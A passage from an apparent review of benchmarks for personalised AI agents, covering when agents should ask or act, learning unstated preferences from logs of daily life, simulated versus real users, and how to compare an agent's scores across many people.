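Kimi K2.5's proactivity score also depends on how it is averaged. If every intent counted equally, the score would be about 54% instead of 43.1%, because the pharmacist's tasks contain 195 of the 524 intents and Kimi K2.5 did much better on them than on the other tasks.

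### Acting without a request

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which the user hasn't asked for anything. The benchmark runs on a simulated Android phone and has four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Of its 192 tasks, 42 have explicit instructions, 86 have vague ones such as "order lunch for me today", and 64 have none.

In the tasks without instructions, the agent sees the time, the place, the phone's screen and a log of the user's past behaviour. It can act, propose an action or stay silent. When a user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the agent might order coffee, offer to order it or do nothing. The researchers present each situation to all four users, so the right choice depends on the person's routine. The main results use logs with about 25% extra events unrelated to the user's habits, such as advertisements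 and accidental taps.

In these tasks, Chen and colleagues measure how often the agent acts when it should, how often it stays silent when it should, and how often it stops after the user says no. A single rate would be easy to game, since an agent that never acted would score perfectly on silence. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B came fairly close to that. It stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence but acted in only 31.8% of those that called for action, compared with 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

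Sonnet had the best overall success rate, 60.4%. With explicit instructions, it completed 94.4% of the easy tasks and 70.8% of the hard ones, but with vague instructions it completed only 44.2% of tasks. Without instructions, it completed 84.4% of the easy tasks and 53.1% of the hard ones.

The agent often went ahead without enough reason to think the user would approve. On vague requests, two thirds of its failures came from asking too little. When it had no instructions, 60% of its failures came from stepping in when it should have stayed silent, although that is only about 12 failures.

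Asking more questions didn't guarantee better results in this benchmark either, because an agent also has to act on the answers. Seed 2.0 Pro asked roughly twice as many questions per task as Sonnet but did worse on vague requests.

The restaurant example leaves out a useful option between inferring and asking, which is to propose an action. If Jordan eats at the same place most Fridays, the agent could ask, "Shall I book the usual place for two at 7:30?" Jordan can confirm or correct everything in one short reply. But under *iPrefBench*'s rules, the judge might count the question about the restaurant as a needless request.

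### When the history gives no clear answer

*iPrefBench* can treat a question as needless only because it ensures that the history contains the answer. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, reviewers revised Jordan's data until it supported a clear one. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes many of the cases where it is hardest to decide whether to ask.

Suppose Jordan asks an agent to book "my usual restaurant" for dinner with a guest tomorrow, and 12 of Jordan's last 20 dinners out were at one restaurant and eight at another. Jordan might mean the more frequent one, the one Jordan goes to on that day of the week, or the one Jordan goes to with that guest. Real histories often conflict like this, and penalising an agent for asking would be odd.

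The ask-only label can be too strict as well. If 18 of those 20 bookings were for two people, the agent can infer a likely party size, even though it can't know who is coming tomorrow. Whether a detail is inferable or ask-only is therefore often a matter of probability.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, build this uncertainty into a mathematical model. Let p be the probability that the missing detail is somewhere in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

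q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

The numerator is the chance that the detail is there, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that k searches all fail, either because the detail isn't there or because they miss it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, which falls to 21%, 14% and 8% with each successive failure. After enough failed searches, it makes more sense for the agent to ask about the detail than to keep looking for it.

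Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the user can reply while the agent works. An agent planning Jordan's dinner could ask about the party size first and look up the restaurant while it waits. Recall and precision don't capture this benefit, since a question counts the same no matter when the agent asks it.

In the model, a successful search always finds the right answer, so the model doesn't cover a search that turns up two plausible restaurants. Test-makers could measure this ambiguity by showing the same history to a dozen people and asking each to name the usual restaurant. If eleven agree, the agent probably doesn't need to ask, but if only seven do, the test shouldn't penalize it for asking.

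### What a wrong guess would cost

Whether a question is worthwhile also depends on what happens if the agent guesses wrong. Let e be the chance that its best guess is wrong, L the harm that mistake would do to the user, and c the burden of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when eL is greater than c.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure which restaurant Jordan means, and answering a question would take Jordan one minute. If Jordan can cancel for free, fixing a wrong booking might take three minutes. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes, so the agent should book the table and say which restaurant it chose. If the restaurant takes a non-refundable deposit, and Jordan would rather spend an hour on the phone than lose it, the expected loss is at least 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, so the agent should ask even though it is still 80% sure.

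Free cancellation matters because it lets Jordan correct the agent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the value of asking first with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. The agent can therefore rely more on its own guesses when writing a draft than when sending an email.

The user's answer might also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) considers an agent that can't tell whether a preference has really changed, as with Jordan's seats. It defines κ as the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake, and ε as the probability that the answer is wrong. An agent that always follows the answer should ask when κ + ε is less than e. In the restaurant example, κ is 1/3 with free cancellation and 1/60 with the deposit. If Jordan's answers were wrong 5% of the time, asking would still be worthwhile only with the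 deposit.

People make a similar trade-off, but not very precisely. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people how they would respond to instructions that were sometimes ambiguous. People were more inclined to ask when the instruction was ambiguous and when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet. Ambiguity had the larger estimated effect (19.9 against 4.5, on ratings from 0 to 100), but people were no more inclined to ask when an instruction had three possible meanings than when it had two.

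Agents can take the burden of their questions into account when told to. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it, in tasks that included booking flights and shopping online. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, by up to 1.36 points of utility when that effort was high. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. It scored 56%, compared with 64.9% when the user was a supervisor, but gained more per question (0.13% against 0.09%). Whether a busy user would prefer this depends on what went wrong in the tasks that the agent no longer completed.

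Recall and precision don't account for the stakes. Missing the party size lowers recall as much as missing a minor seating preference, and checking the restaurant before paying a deposit lowers precision as much as checking it before a free booking. Other tests also penalize caution. In 11.2% of the lower-scoring cases in *PersonaCUABench*, the user had asked to review a draft or finish the job personally. The agent stopped as requested, and the checking program marked the task as a failure.

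Test-makers could weight each missing detail by how much trouble a wrong guess would cause the persona, and count a question as needless only if answering it would be more trouble than the mistakes it was likely to prevent. For the restaurant, they would need to record the cancellation terms along with the booking history.

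## Learning unstated preferences from weeks of real behaviour

Weighting a missing detail by how serious a wrong guess would be requires somebody to know the right answer. The person may be unable to state a tacit preference, such as the consultant's habit of not claiming for coffee on days when a client paid for dinner. The tester still needs a correct answer, known as the ground truth, to mark the agent against.

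A tester could hold back part of her records, give the agent her claims up to June, and have it predict which July receipts she claimed for. These are real decisions, but the rule rarely affects them. Suppose she buys 40 coffees in July, two of them on days when a client paid for dinner. An agent that predicts she claimed for every coffee is right 95% of the time without having learned the rule. The tester could score those two days separately, but two cases are too few to tell whether she followed a rule or just lost a couple of receipts. And once an agent files her claims, her records partly reflect the agent's choices instead of hers.

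The tester could instead show her two versions of one day's claim, one with the coffee and one without. She might pick the right one without being able to explain why, but she might also make up her mind on the spot.

### A month of logs and a hundred questions

JARVIS-Bench, introduced in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can predict a person's answers to questions about everyday preferences from a log of their daily life. The study enrolled 70 people, who recorded meals, work, sleep, shopping, travel and entertainment in a phone app. Participants could also add photographs, notes on their mood and a flag for moments when they would have liked help. Each person answered 100 preference questions, with four options per question. The final set covers 42 people, with 28 to 44 days of logs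 each.

People's own logs have gaps, so the researchers added synthetic events between the real ones. A language model first condensed each person's survey answers into a summary that didn't mention any specific question or answer option. The model then used the summary to plan each day and write extra events that showed preferences only through behaviour, such as a late dinner or a reordered errand. The real entries kept their original wording. Each finished log had about 440 events, roughly half of them synthetic. Participants reviewed a sample of the synthetic events and had to confirm that the whole log was plausible as a period of their own life.

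Zhang and colleagues tested 54 models with five levels of user data. These are the scores of four of them:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user data | 35.0% | 35.4% | 34.8% | 35.5% |
| First 14 days of the log | 51.2% | 50.0% | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| Full log | 55.0% | 54.0% | 47.8% | 47.0% |
| Full log and persona profile | 58.9% | 57.2% | 52.0% | 50.3% |
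| Full log, profile and survey summary | 73.2% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 59.9% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The 54 models averaged 34.8% with no user data, presumably beating chance because some answers are more common than others. With the full log, they averaged 47.2%. The persona profile added only 3.5 points. Most of the log's benefit came early. GPT-6 Astra gained 16 points from the first two weeks and less than four points from the remaining two to four weeks.

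The best score was 73.2%, but the model had a summary of the answers it was predicting, so this score doesn't measure learning from behaviour. The relevant score for an agent that has to learn by watching is 55.0%.

Newer models did not always do better. With the survey summary, Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost five points lower than Opus 4.5, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 50.0% against 62.5% for Haiku 4.5. The settings may explain part of this, because Opus 4.5 ran at its default reasoning level, while the researchers set other Claude models to low effort where they could. With only the log, the two Opus models were less than a point apart.

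Preferences that showed up only in small details, such as the consultant's coffee, were the hardest. Even with the survey summary, models typically got about 50% of these right, compared with 68% of those that required combining several pieces of evidence.

### How much the real entries contributed

Because the synthetic events derive from the survey answers, a model that reads them may partly be recovering the survey from its own by-products. Zhang and colleagues checked this by removing every synthetic event and running four models again:

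| Model | No user data | Real entries only | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 14.4 points from the full log but only 3.4 from the entries the person had actually recorded. The smallest model did worse with those entries than with none.

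Zhang and colleagues conclude that the synthetic events only make existing evidence denser. When they had a different model rewrite the logs of 15 people, the ranking of five models didn't change. That is good evidence that the test doesn't favour models from the generator's own family, but the replacement generator worked from the same survey answers, so it doesn't settle where the extra points came from. Removing the synthetic events also halves the length of the log, and a shorter log might be harder to learn from. A cleaner comparison would add the same number of synthetic events, written by a model without access to the survey. Without that comparison, the 12-point average gain is weak evidence that models can learn this much from a month of ordinary life.

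### Predicting when someone wants help

For another task, the researchers took moments from the real logs and asked whether the person would have wanted help. Only 15 participants had suitable entries, which provided 254 moments. The participants had wanted help in 111 of them. The model saw the earlier log and that day's candidate moments.

The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct alerts ÷ (2 × correct alerts + false alarms + missed moments)

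Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the best pooled score, 70.5%, but its per-user average was only 45.1%. One likely reason is that a user who wanted help only once counts as a zero in the per-user average if the model misses that moment.

Even the pooled score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always predicted "wants help" would have an F1 of 60.8% (222 ÷ 365), with 111 correct alerts and 143 false alarms. When the ten models read the moments as text, three scored slightly below that and GPT-5 Nano scored only 53.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also had to say why the person wanted help, and its reason matched the person's own in 27.0% of the 111 cases. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 Mini working from photographs, reached 39.6%. The reason matters because an agent that steps in at the right moment with the wrong kind of help is still a nuisance. The researchers didn't test newer models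 such as GPT-6 Astra on this task, and those might do better.

A similar problem affects the task of predicting whether a person's mood is positive, negative or mixed. The best pooled result was 69.9%, but 78 of the 123 events were positive, so always answering "positive" would score 63.4%.

### Who is missing, and what a survey answer can show

The final set excludes forty per cent of the participants. Fourteen logged too little, six left the survey incomplete, and eight did not confirm that the finished log resembled their lives. Excluding those eight protects the quality of the data, but it also removes people whose behaviour the generator reproduced badly, possibly because their habits were unusual, and such people are especially important in a test of adaptation to individuals. Three quarters of the participants lived in the United States, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

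The survey also doesn't test whether a model acts on the preferences it predicts. A model might correctly predict that a person prefers quiet restaurants and then book a table beside the kitchen. The survey doesn't cover every tacit preference either. People could answer all 100 questions once they saw the options, so the preferences were unstated in the log but not necessarily hard to state.

### Would people give the same answers again?

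Zhang and colleagues treat each participant's answers as correct by definition, which makes 100% the highest possible score. But each person took the survey only once, and people don't always answer the same question the same way.

Two large studies give similar figures for general surveys. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans repeated 17 tasks about two to four weeks after first doing them. The tasks included deciding whether to buy products at given prices. The average agreement was 81.72%, with partial credit for near misses (a 5 followed by a 6 on a seven-point scale counts as 83%). In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults agreed with their own answers to the General Social Survey 79.5% of the time after two weeks. Many of those questions concern politics,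 religion and family, and people may have firmer views on these than on errands.

Answers about finer preferences seem less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, some more personalised than others, and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

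Health research shows a similar pattern. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer twice about whether they would want a test, but only 58% chose the same price band again and 33% named the same exact price. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents were given the same choice between service packages twice and gave the same answer 57.9% of the time. These decisions are very different from tasks like filing receipts, but the results suggest that testers should ask coarse questions where possible.

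A simple model shows what inconsistency would do to the highest achievable score. Suppose a person has one settled answer to each four-option question, gives it with probability a, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. If the two attempts are independent, they agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)² ÷ 3

If people repeat 80% of their answers, a is about 0.89, so an agent that knew every settled answer would score about 89%. If they repeat only 60%, it would score about 76%, and GPT-6 Astra's 55.0% would be much closer to the limit, though still well below it. The limit wouldn't apply to the 73.2%, because a summary of the survey answers can also include that day's slips.

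Some questions about a person's preferences may have no settled answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which people rated identical chatbot replies differently. In 57% of them, the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference, and in another 32%, people seemed to have formed a view while answering. To help find such questions, JARVIS-Bench's builders could give participants the survey again a few weeks later and report scores separately for the answers that stayed the same.

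### Inventing the people instead

An invented person's preferences don't change between surveys, because they are whatever the generator wrote down. Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) created such people for *P-ContextBench* by having a language model turn 100 demographic profiles into life stories, extract 10,088 hidden facts from them, and scatter hints through simulated messages and calendars. For example, a hidden illness might appear only as pharmacy pickups and copayments.

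The 4,810 test cases include recovering facts, tracking changes, inferring broader patterns and handling requests that conflict with a person's circumstances. In one case, a user who feels fine asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. The agent has to work out which pill the user means and advise against skipping it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the five models tested, scored 94.8% on facts from a single app and 64.2% on requests that conflicted with the person's circumstances. It received full credit in all three runs for 4.8% of those requests. Brown and colleagues call this a reliability gap, but average accuracy includes partial credit, so an agent that gave the same incomplete answer three times would also show a gap. Incomplete answers were common across the models, with 81% of failures on questions about changing circumstances leaving out a required fact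 about the present.

The researchers kept a set of hints only if another language model could confidently recover the intended facts from it. This filter makes the cases fair, but it excludes habits that leave only faint or ambiguous traces. Brown and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues to support building simulated people from long interviews. But Park and colleagues interviewed real people, whereas a language model gave the interview answers in *P-ContextBench*.

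### How far simulated people differ from real ones

Park and colleagues also tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could imitate their participants. Given only demographic details, it matched 60.4% of their answers to the General Social Survey. Always choosing the most popular answer would have matched 59.3%. A short self-description did no better than demographics, at 59.7%, but a two-hour interview combined with other survey answers raised the figure to 72.8%. The participants themselves matched 79.5% of their own answers when they took the survey again. The extra material did not improve the model's predictions of their choices in economic games with real money.

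*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results. The researchers gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the real person in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy, again with partial credit, was 0.748 with all the personal data, 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others. The twins' answers also varied less than people's and leaned towards stereotypes and overly rational choices.

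The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues chose new situations. A tester who asks a simulated consultant to decide which coffees to claim as expenses is also presenting a new situation, and a personality questionnaire is unlikely to help with it.

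Simulated users also make an agent's job easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then ran the same agent with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o playing the customer. They were also less polite and gave fewer details up front.

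People also disagreed with the automatic marking. Of the conversations that the checking program marked as failures, they considered 70.6% successful, and they considered a third of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were acting out somebody else's request and wouldn't have to live with a wrong booking, so their judgement isn't always better. Even so, this disagreement is a reason to repeat part of any simulated test with real users, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

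### When the evidence supports no single answer

Real histories can also conflict in ways that no amount of further reading will resolve. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built a benchmark called TANGLE from 541 such cases, spread over 40 invented personas. The conflicts take three forms:

- The preference depends on a context that the request leaves out (193 cases). The fastest way to reach a colleague depends on where he is working, for example.
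- The person keeps switching back and forth (121 cases), as with a sleep routine that the person adopts, abandons and tries again.
- Sources disagree, and it is unclear which one has authority (227 cases). A written insurance policy might require one set of documents, while somebody has mentioned an exception.

No single answer is correct, so two LLM judges score the agent's conduct. They give up to four points each for noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable confidence, asking a useful question and staying faithful to the records. None of the five models reached an average of 15 out of 20, even when given all the relevant records. They were better at noticing conflicts than at acting sensibly on them. When a person's habits kept switching, the models averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but only about 0.7 for asking a useful question. They accurately described how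 often the person had given up a routine, but then recommended it as though the person would now stick to it.

Fixed rules don't reliably reveal a person's preferences. Following the most recent choice works for Jordan in *iPrefBench*, who switched from window seats to aisle seats and stayed with them, but the latest booking is a poor guide for someone who alternates between the two. When Yang and colleagues tried following the majority in the cases that depended on context, 28.0% were ties, so the rule gave no answer.

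An agent can also lose evidence of the conflict before it starts to reason. Many agents store short notes from past conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Of four such memory systems, the best preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases and the worst in 46.2%. For example, a note could accurately record that the consultant claims for coffee but omit the dates and the dinners, which any model would need to discover the exception.

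TANGLE's conflicts are invented, and its marking scheme favours caution, so a high score wouldn't show that users find the agent's hesitation helpful. But unlike a multiple-choice survey, it allows for preferences that depend on the situation. Someone who eats breakfast only on office days has to pick one answer in a survey, and the tester then marks an agent wrong for saying it depends.

To check whether the consultant is consistent about claiming for coffee, a tester could show her several of her past days, ask which receipts she would claim for, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. If her answers agree with each other and with what she did at the time, the tester can reasonably expect the agent to follow the pattern. Otherwise, the agent should get credit for leaving the coffee in the draft claim and pointing it out to her before submitting.

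## Comparing one agent across many people

Suppose testers have decided what counts as a correct result for each of four people: the consultant, her colleague, a student and a retired teacher. All four ask an agent to file a receipt, tidy an inbox, book a trip and find an old document. Agent A files the receipt and books the trip correctly for everyone, but always fails at the inbox and the document. Agent B does all four tasks correctly for the consultant and the student, but none for the other two.

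Each agent succeeds in eight of 16 attempts, so both average 50%, even though they suit different people. An office manager choosing for the whole group would probably want A, because it handles receipts and trips for everyone. No task works for everyone with B, but the consultant would be better off with it.

### Four scores from the same results

Besides the pooled average, which counts every attempt equally, and the per-user average, which counts every person equally, testers can report two other scores:

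- The worst-user score is the lowest success rate that any one person gets.
- The all-success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes for every person.

The table adds an Agent C, which files receipts and books trips for the consultant and the student, but tidies inboxes and finds documents for the other two.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
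| Per-user average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-user score | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All-success rate | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The two averages are equal here only because everyone has four tasks. They were far apart on JARVIS-Bench, where some people had many more moments to predict than others.

*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian et al., 2026) tested agents on questions about the files of a student, a lawyer and a financial analyst. ChatGPT's agent mode answered 31.2% of the factual questions correctly for the student, 90.3% for the lawyer and 67.0% for the analyst. The overall figure, 62.8%, averages the three users' scores. The percentages are consistent with totals of 215, 103 and 203 questions respectively. If those counts are right, pooling all the questions would give about 57%, because the student has the most questions and the lowest score. Either average would lead the student to expect far more correct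 answers than the agent gave.

Adding people to a test can lower its worst-user score and all-success rate but can't raise them, so these measures are comparable only between tests with the same number of people.

### Person, task and the combination

Let yₚₜ be the agent's result for person p on task t. Statisticians split it into parts:

yₚₜ = μ + aₚ + bₜ + cₚₜ + eₚₜ

Here μ is the overall average. The person effect aₚ is how much better or worse the agent does for this person than for others, and the task effect bₜ is how much easier or harder this task is than others. The interaction cₚₜ depends on the combination of person and task, as when an agent handles the colleague's inbox but not his receipts. The error eₚₜ is luck, which would change if the agent tried again.

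The results of agents A, B and C vary by the same total amount. All of A's variation comes from the tasks, all of B's from the people, and all of C's from the interaction between people and tasks.

With only one persona, testers can't separate these parts. If they tested B only on the consultant, it would score 100%, and they wouldn't know that it fails all of her colleague's tasks. If they tested C only on her, they would get the right average, 50%, but they would conclude that C needs to improve at inboxes and documents, when for her colleague it fails at receipts and trips. A large interaction therefore makes a one-persona benchmark a poor guide to which tasks are hard, even when its overall score is about right. For example, the tasks that agents fail on Michael Scott's desktop may not be the ones they would fail on someone else's.

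An evaluation has to repeat the same task for the same person to separate the interaction from luck. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users different personalities and found that an agent passed the same task 50% of the time with one personality and 100% with another. But the experiment had only 19 simulations across five tasks and four personalities, about one per combination, so luck could easily explain the difference.

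### How many people a test needs

An agent's true score for a person is the score it would get if testers could give that person an endless supply of tasks. If true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across people, the average true score of n randomly chosen people will typically differ from the average for everyone by about 10 ÷ √n points. This standard error is 10 points with one person, 5.8 with three, 3.2 with ten and 1.5 with 42, the number of people in JARVIS-Bench.

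Adding tasks from the same person doesn't reduce the error caused by differences between people. Suppose the agent succeeds about half the time on average, and its success rate varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing it on 100 tasks from one person gives a total standard error of 11.2 points, and 1,000 tasks reduce that only to 10.1. Testing it on ten tasks from each of ten people, also 100 tasks in total, gives about 5.9 points.

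Testers who only want to know which of two agents is better may need fewer people, as long as both agents work for the same people. If a chaotic mailbox lowers both agents' scores by 20 points, the difference between them stays the same. The number of people needed then depends on how much that difference varies from person to person.

Finding the people an agent serves badly requires testing many more people. If one person in 50 has a habit that the agent always gets wrong, a random sample of 42 people has a 43% chance of including nobody with that habit. Invented personas aren't a random sample, and ten from the same generator may be more alike than ten randomly chosen people.

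### The same request on ten people's phones

*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) introduces PAIR, a test of whether an agent can carry out the same request in different people's apps. PAIR uses ten profiles from an existing set of invented users and fills ten simulated phone apps, including Spotify, Reddit and WeChat, with content suited to each user's interests. The menus and buttons stay the same for everyone, but the posts, songs and chats differ.

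Each app has three tasks, such as opening a post or adding a liked song to a new playlist, and each task has four versions. The target is either a common item, which appears in everybody's app, or a personal item from the user's own content. The instruction is either explicit, giving the item's visible title, or implicit, such as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". This makes 120 tests per user and 1,200 across all ten users. The all-success rate is the share of the 120 tests that an agent passes for every user.

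| Agent | Average success | All-success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (9B) | 53.7% | 21.7% |
| MAI-UI (8B) | 53.4% | 25.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 (8B) | 49.5% | 16.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (7B) | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 47.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 47.5% | 22.5% |

The six agents had a mean success rate of 50.0%. They are all fairly small open models (the table gives their sizes in billions of parameters), so leading commercial agents would probably do better.

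If success depended only on the task, an agent that averaged 50% would also have an all-success rate of 50%. If each attempt were a coin toss, the all-success rate for ten people would be about 0.1%. The real rates fall in between, so the task mattered a great deal, but so did the person or the combination of person and task. Luck within a run is a less likely explanation, because the researchers had turned off random sampling in the models. The agents also rank differently on the two measures, with GUI-Owl third on average success and last on all-success.

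Success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across personas, a gap of 9.3 points. The gap was 6.9 points for common targets and 13.6 for personal ones. The common-target gap is cleaner evidence because everyone had the same instruction and target, and only the surrounding content differed. Part of each gap is chance, because the best and worst of ten sets of results will always differ somewhat.

A range of 9.3 points among ten people suggests a standard deviation of about three points, well below the 10 in the example above. In *HippoCamp*, the standard deviation of the three factual scores is about 30. This makes sense because PAIR varies only the content of the apps, while the people in *HippoCamp* also have different questions, file types and folders. Three people are far too few when scores vary this much.

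Park, Shim and Gong also divided the tasks into steps. The agents completed between 74.6% and 86.2% of the steps they reached on screens that look the same for everyone, and between 65.4% and 71.0% on screens with the user's own content. In a typical mistake, an agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling down to the right one. Personal content probably doesn't account for the whole drop of about 12 points, because picking one title out of 20 is harder than pressing a menu button, no matter whose titles they are.

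Other results suggest that whose phone it is matters less than how explicit the instruction is. Agents succeeded on 59.3% of the explicit instructions and 40.7% of the implicit ones. That difference of 18.6 points is twice the gap between the best-served and worst-served personas. Agents also succeeded more often with common targets (53.5%) than with personal ones (46.6%), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). It may still be real, but ten profiles with 30 tasks each are too few to tell. Some of the implicit instructions may also have been unfair, because the researchers kept tests with unresolved review flags and acknowledge that a description might fit more than one item. Even so, the consultant might gain more from naming the file she wants than from choosing an agent that had been tested on people like her.

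Training the smaller Qwen model on correct demonstrations raised its average success from 47.5% to 55.1% but lowered its all-success rate from 22.5% to 20.0%. Further training, which rewarded the model by comparing its attempts at the same task for different users, raised the two figures to 64.5% and 27.5%. The model was not trained on the ten test users, but the researchers chose the training tasks partly by looking at where agents got mixed results for those users, which may inflate the measured gains.

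### Giving an agent the wrong person's history

In PAIR, the instruction always identifies the target, so the agent doesn't need to know what the user likes. In *AdaptArena*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks whose right answer differs from person to person. They invented ten people and gave each one a value for the same twelve preferences, such as means of transport, phone model, sort order for products, and whether to save things to a wishlist or a cart. If a user asks how long a trip takes, for example, the answer depends on whether that user drives, walks or cycles. The 480 tasks run on copies of a shop, a forum and a map site.

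The user history consists of twelve recordings per person, one for each preference. To make them, a language model that knew the preference used the websites while the researchers saved screenshots. The agent under test finds two relevant recordings, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, summarises the preference that they show. Gemini 3 Pro had the best results:

| What Gemini 3 Pro received | Success rate |
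|---|---|
| No history | 7.7% |
| Another person's history | 7.5% |
| The user's own history | 15.6% |
| A list of all the user's preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the preferences the task needed | 82.9% |

Other benchmarks could easily copy the swapped-history control. Shin and colleagues exchanged recordings between people with the most contradictory preferences, and the gain from the histories disappeared. If the wrong history had helped as much as the right one, the agent would only have been learning how the websites work.

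The 15.6% reflects the limits of this particular method more than the limits of what anyone could learn from the recordings, since two people who watched 60 of them named the right preference 86% of the time. Even when the agent acted on the right preference, it often failed to finish the task. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22.9% of tasks that needed one preference and 8.3% of those that needed two.

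How well the agents followed a user's preferences depended heavily on the kind of preference. On tasks that needed a single preference, three of the models behaved consistently with the user's location 75% of the time and with the user's phone model 70% of the time. They matched the way the user sorts products only 1.7% of the time, and the way the user filters them 3.3% of the time. The agents could pick up facts about a person but almost never how the person works through a list, which is much closer to what PIM researchers study.

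### Experts, beginners and speakers of different dialects

People also differ in how they ask. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with a simulated expert and a simulated non-expert. In an example from the conference slides, the expert asks for the cheapest flight to Singapore, while the non-expert forgets to mention the price. A good agent then asks about price before proposing a flight, while a poor one proposes a $6,000 flight, which needs a manager's approval because it costs more than $5,000.

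On a few easy airline tasks, GPT-5 made the same average progress, 92%, with the expert user and the non-expert. GPT-4.1 fell from 95% with the expert to 82% with the non-expert, and Mistral Nemo fell from 87% to 49%. When the researchers counted only the best of 20 attempts, most of these gaps disappeared, and four of the six agents scored 100% with either user. The average is more informative because a real beginner gets one attempt.

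Which agent scored higher sometimes depended on the user. On a set of 37 everyday tasks, GPT-4o mini scored higher than Mistral Nemo when the expert used them (89% to 84%) but lower when the non-expert did (84% to 92%). These gaps are only two or three tasks, so they are weak evidence that the ranking really differs between users.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had real people in four countries ask a shop's customer-service agent, which ran on GPT-4o, to change or return orders. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of all conversations, but in 50.6% of those with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against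 33.4%, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates for younger adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States did not differ significantly by country. Each participant did four tasks, which is enough to compare groups but far too few to give any one person a meaningful score.

Replacing these participants with simulated ones would be risky. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate varied between 67.0% and 75.9%. A similar change in *UserProxyBench* (2026) moved a single GPT-5.5 agent's average score between 0.644 and 0.796. A gap between an agent's results with a simulated expert and with a simulated beginner may therefore partly reflect how one model plays the two roles.

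### The same files in different folders

These tests vary what people have, what they want and how they ask for it. People also differ in how they keep things, with some filing them and others leaving them in piles, but benchmarks rarely vary this separately from the other factors.

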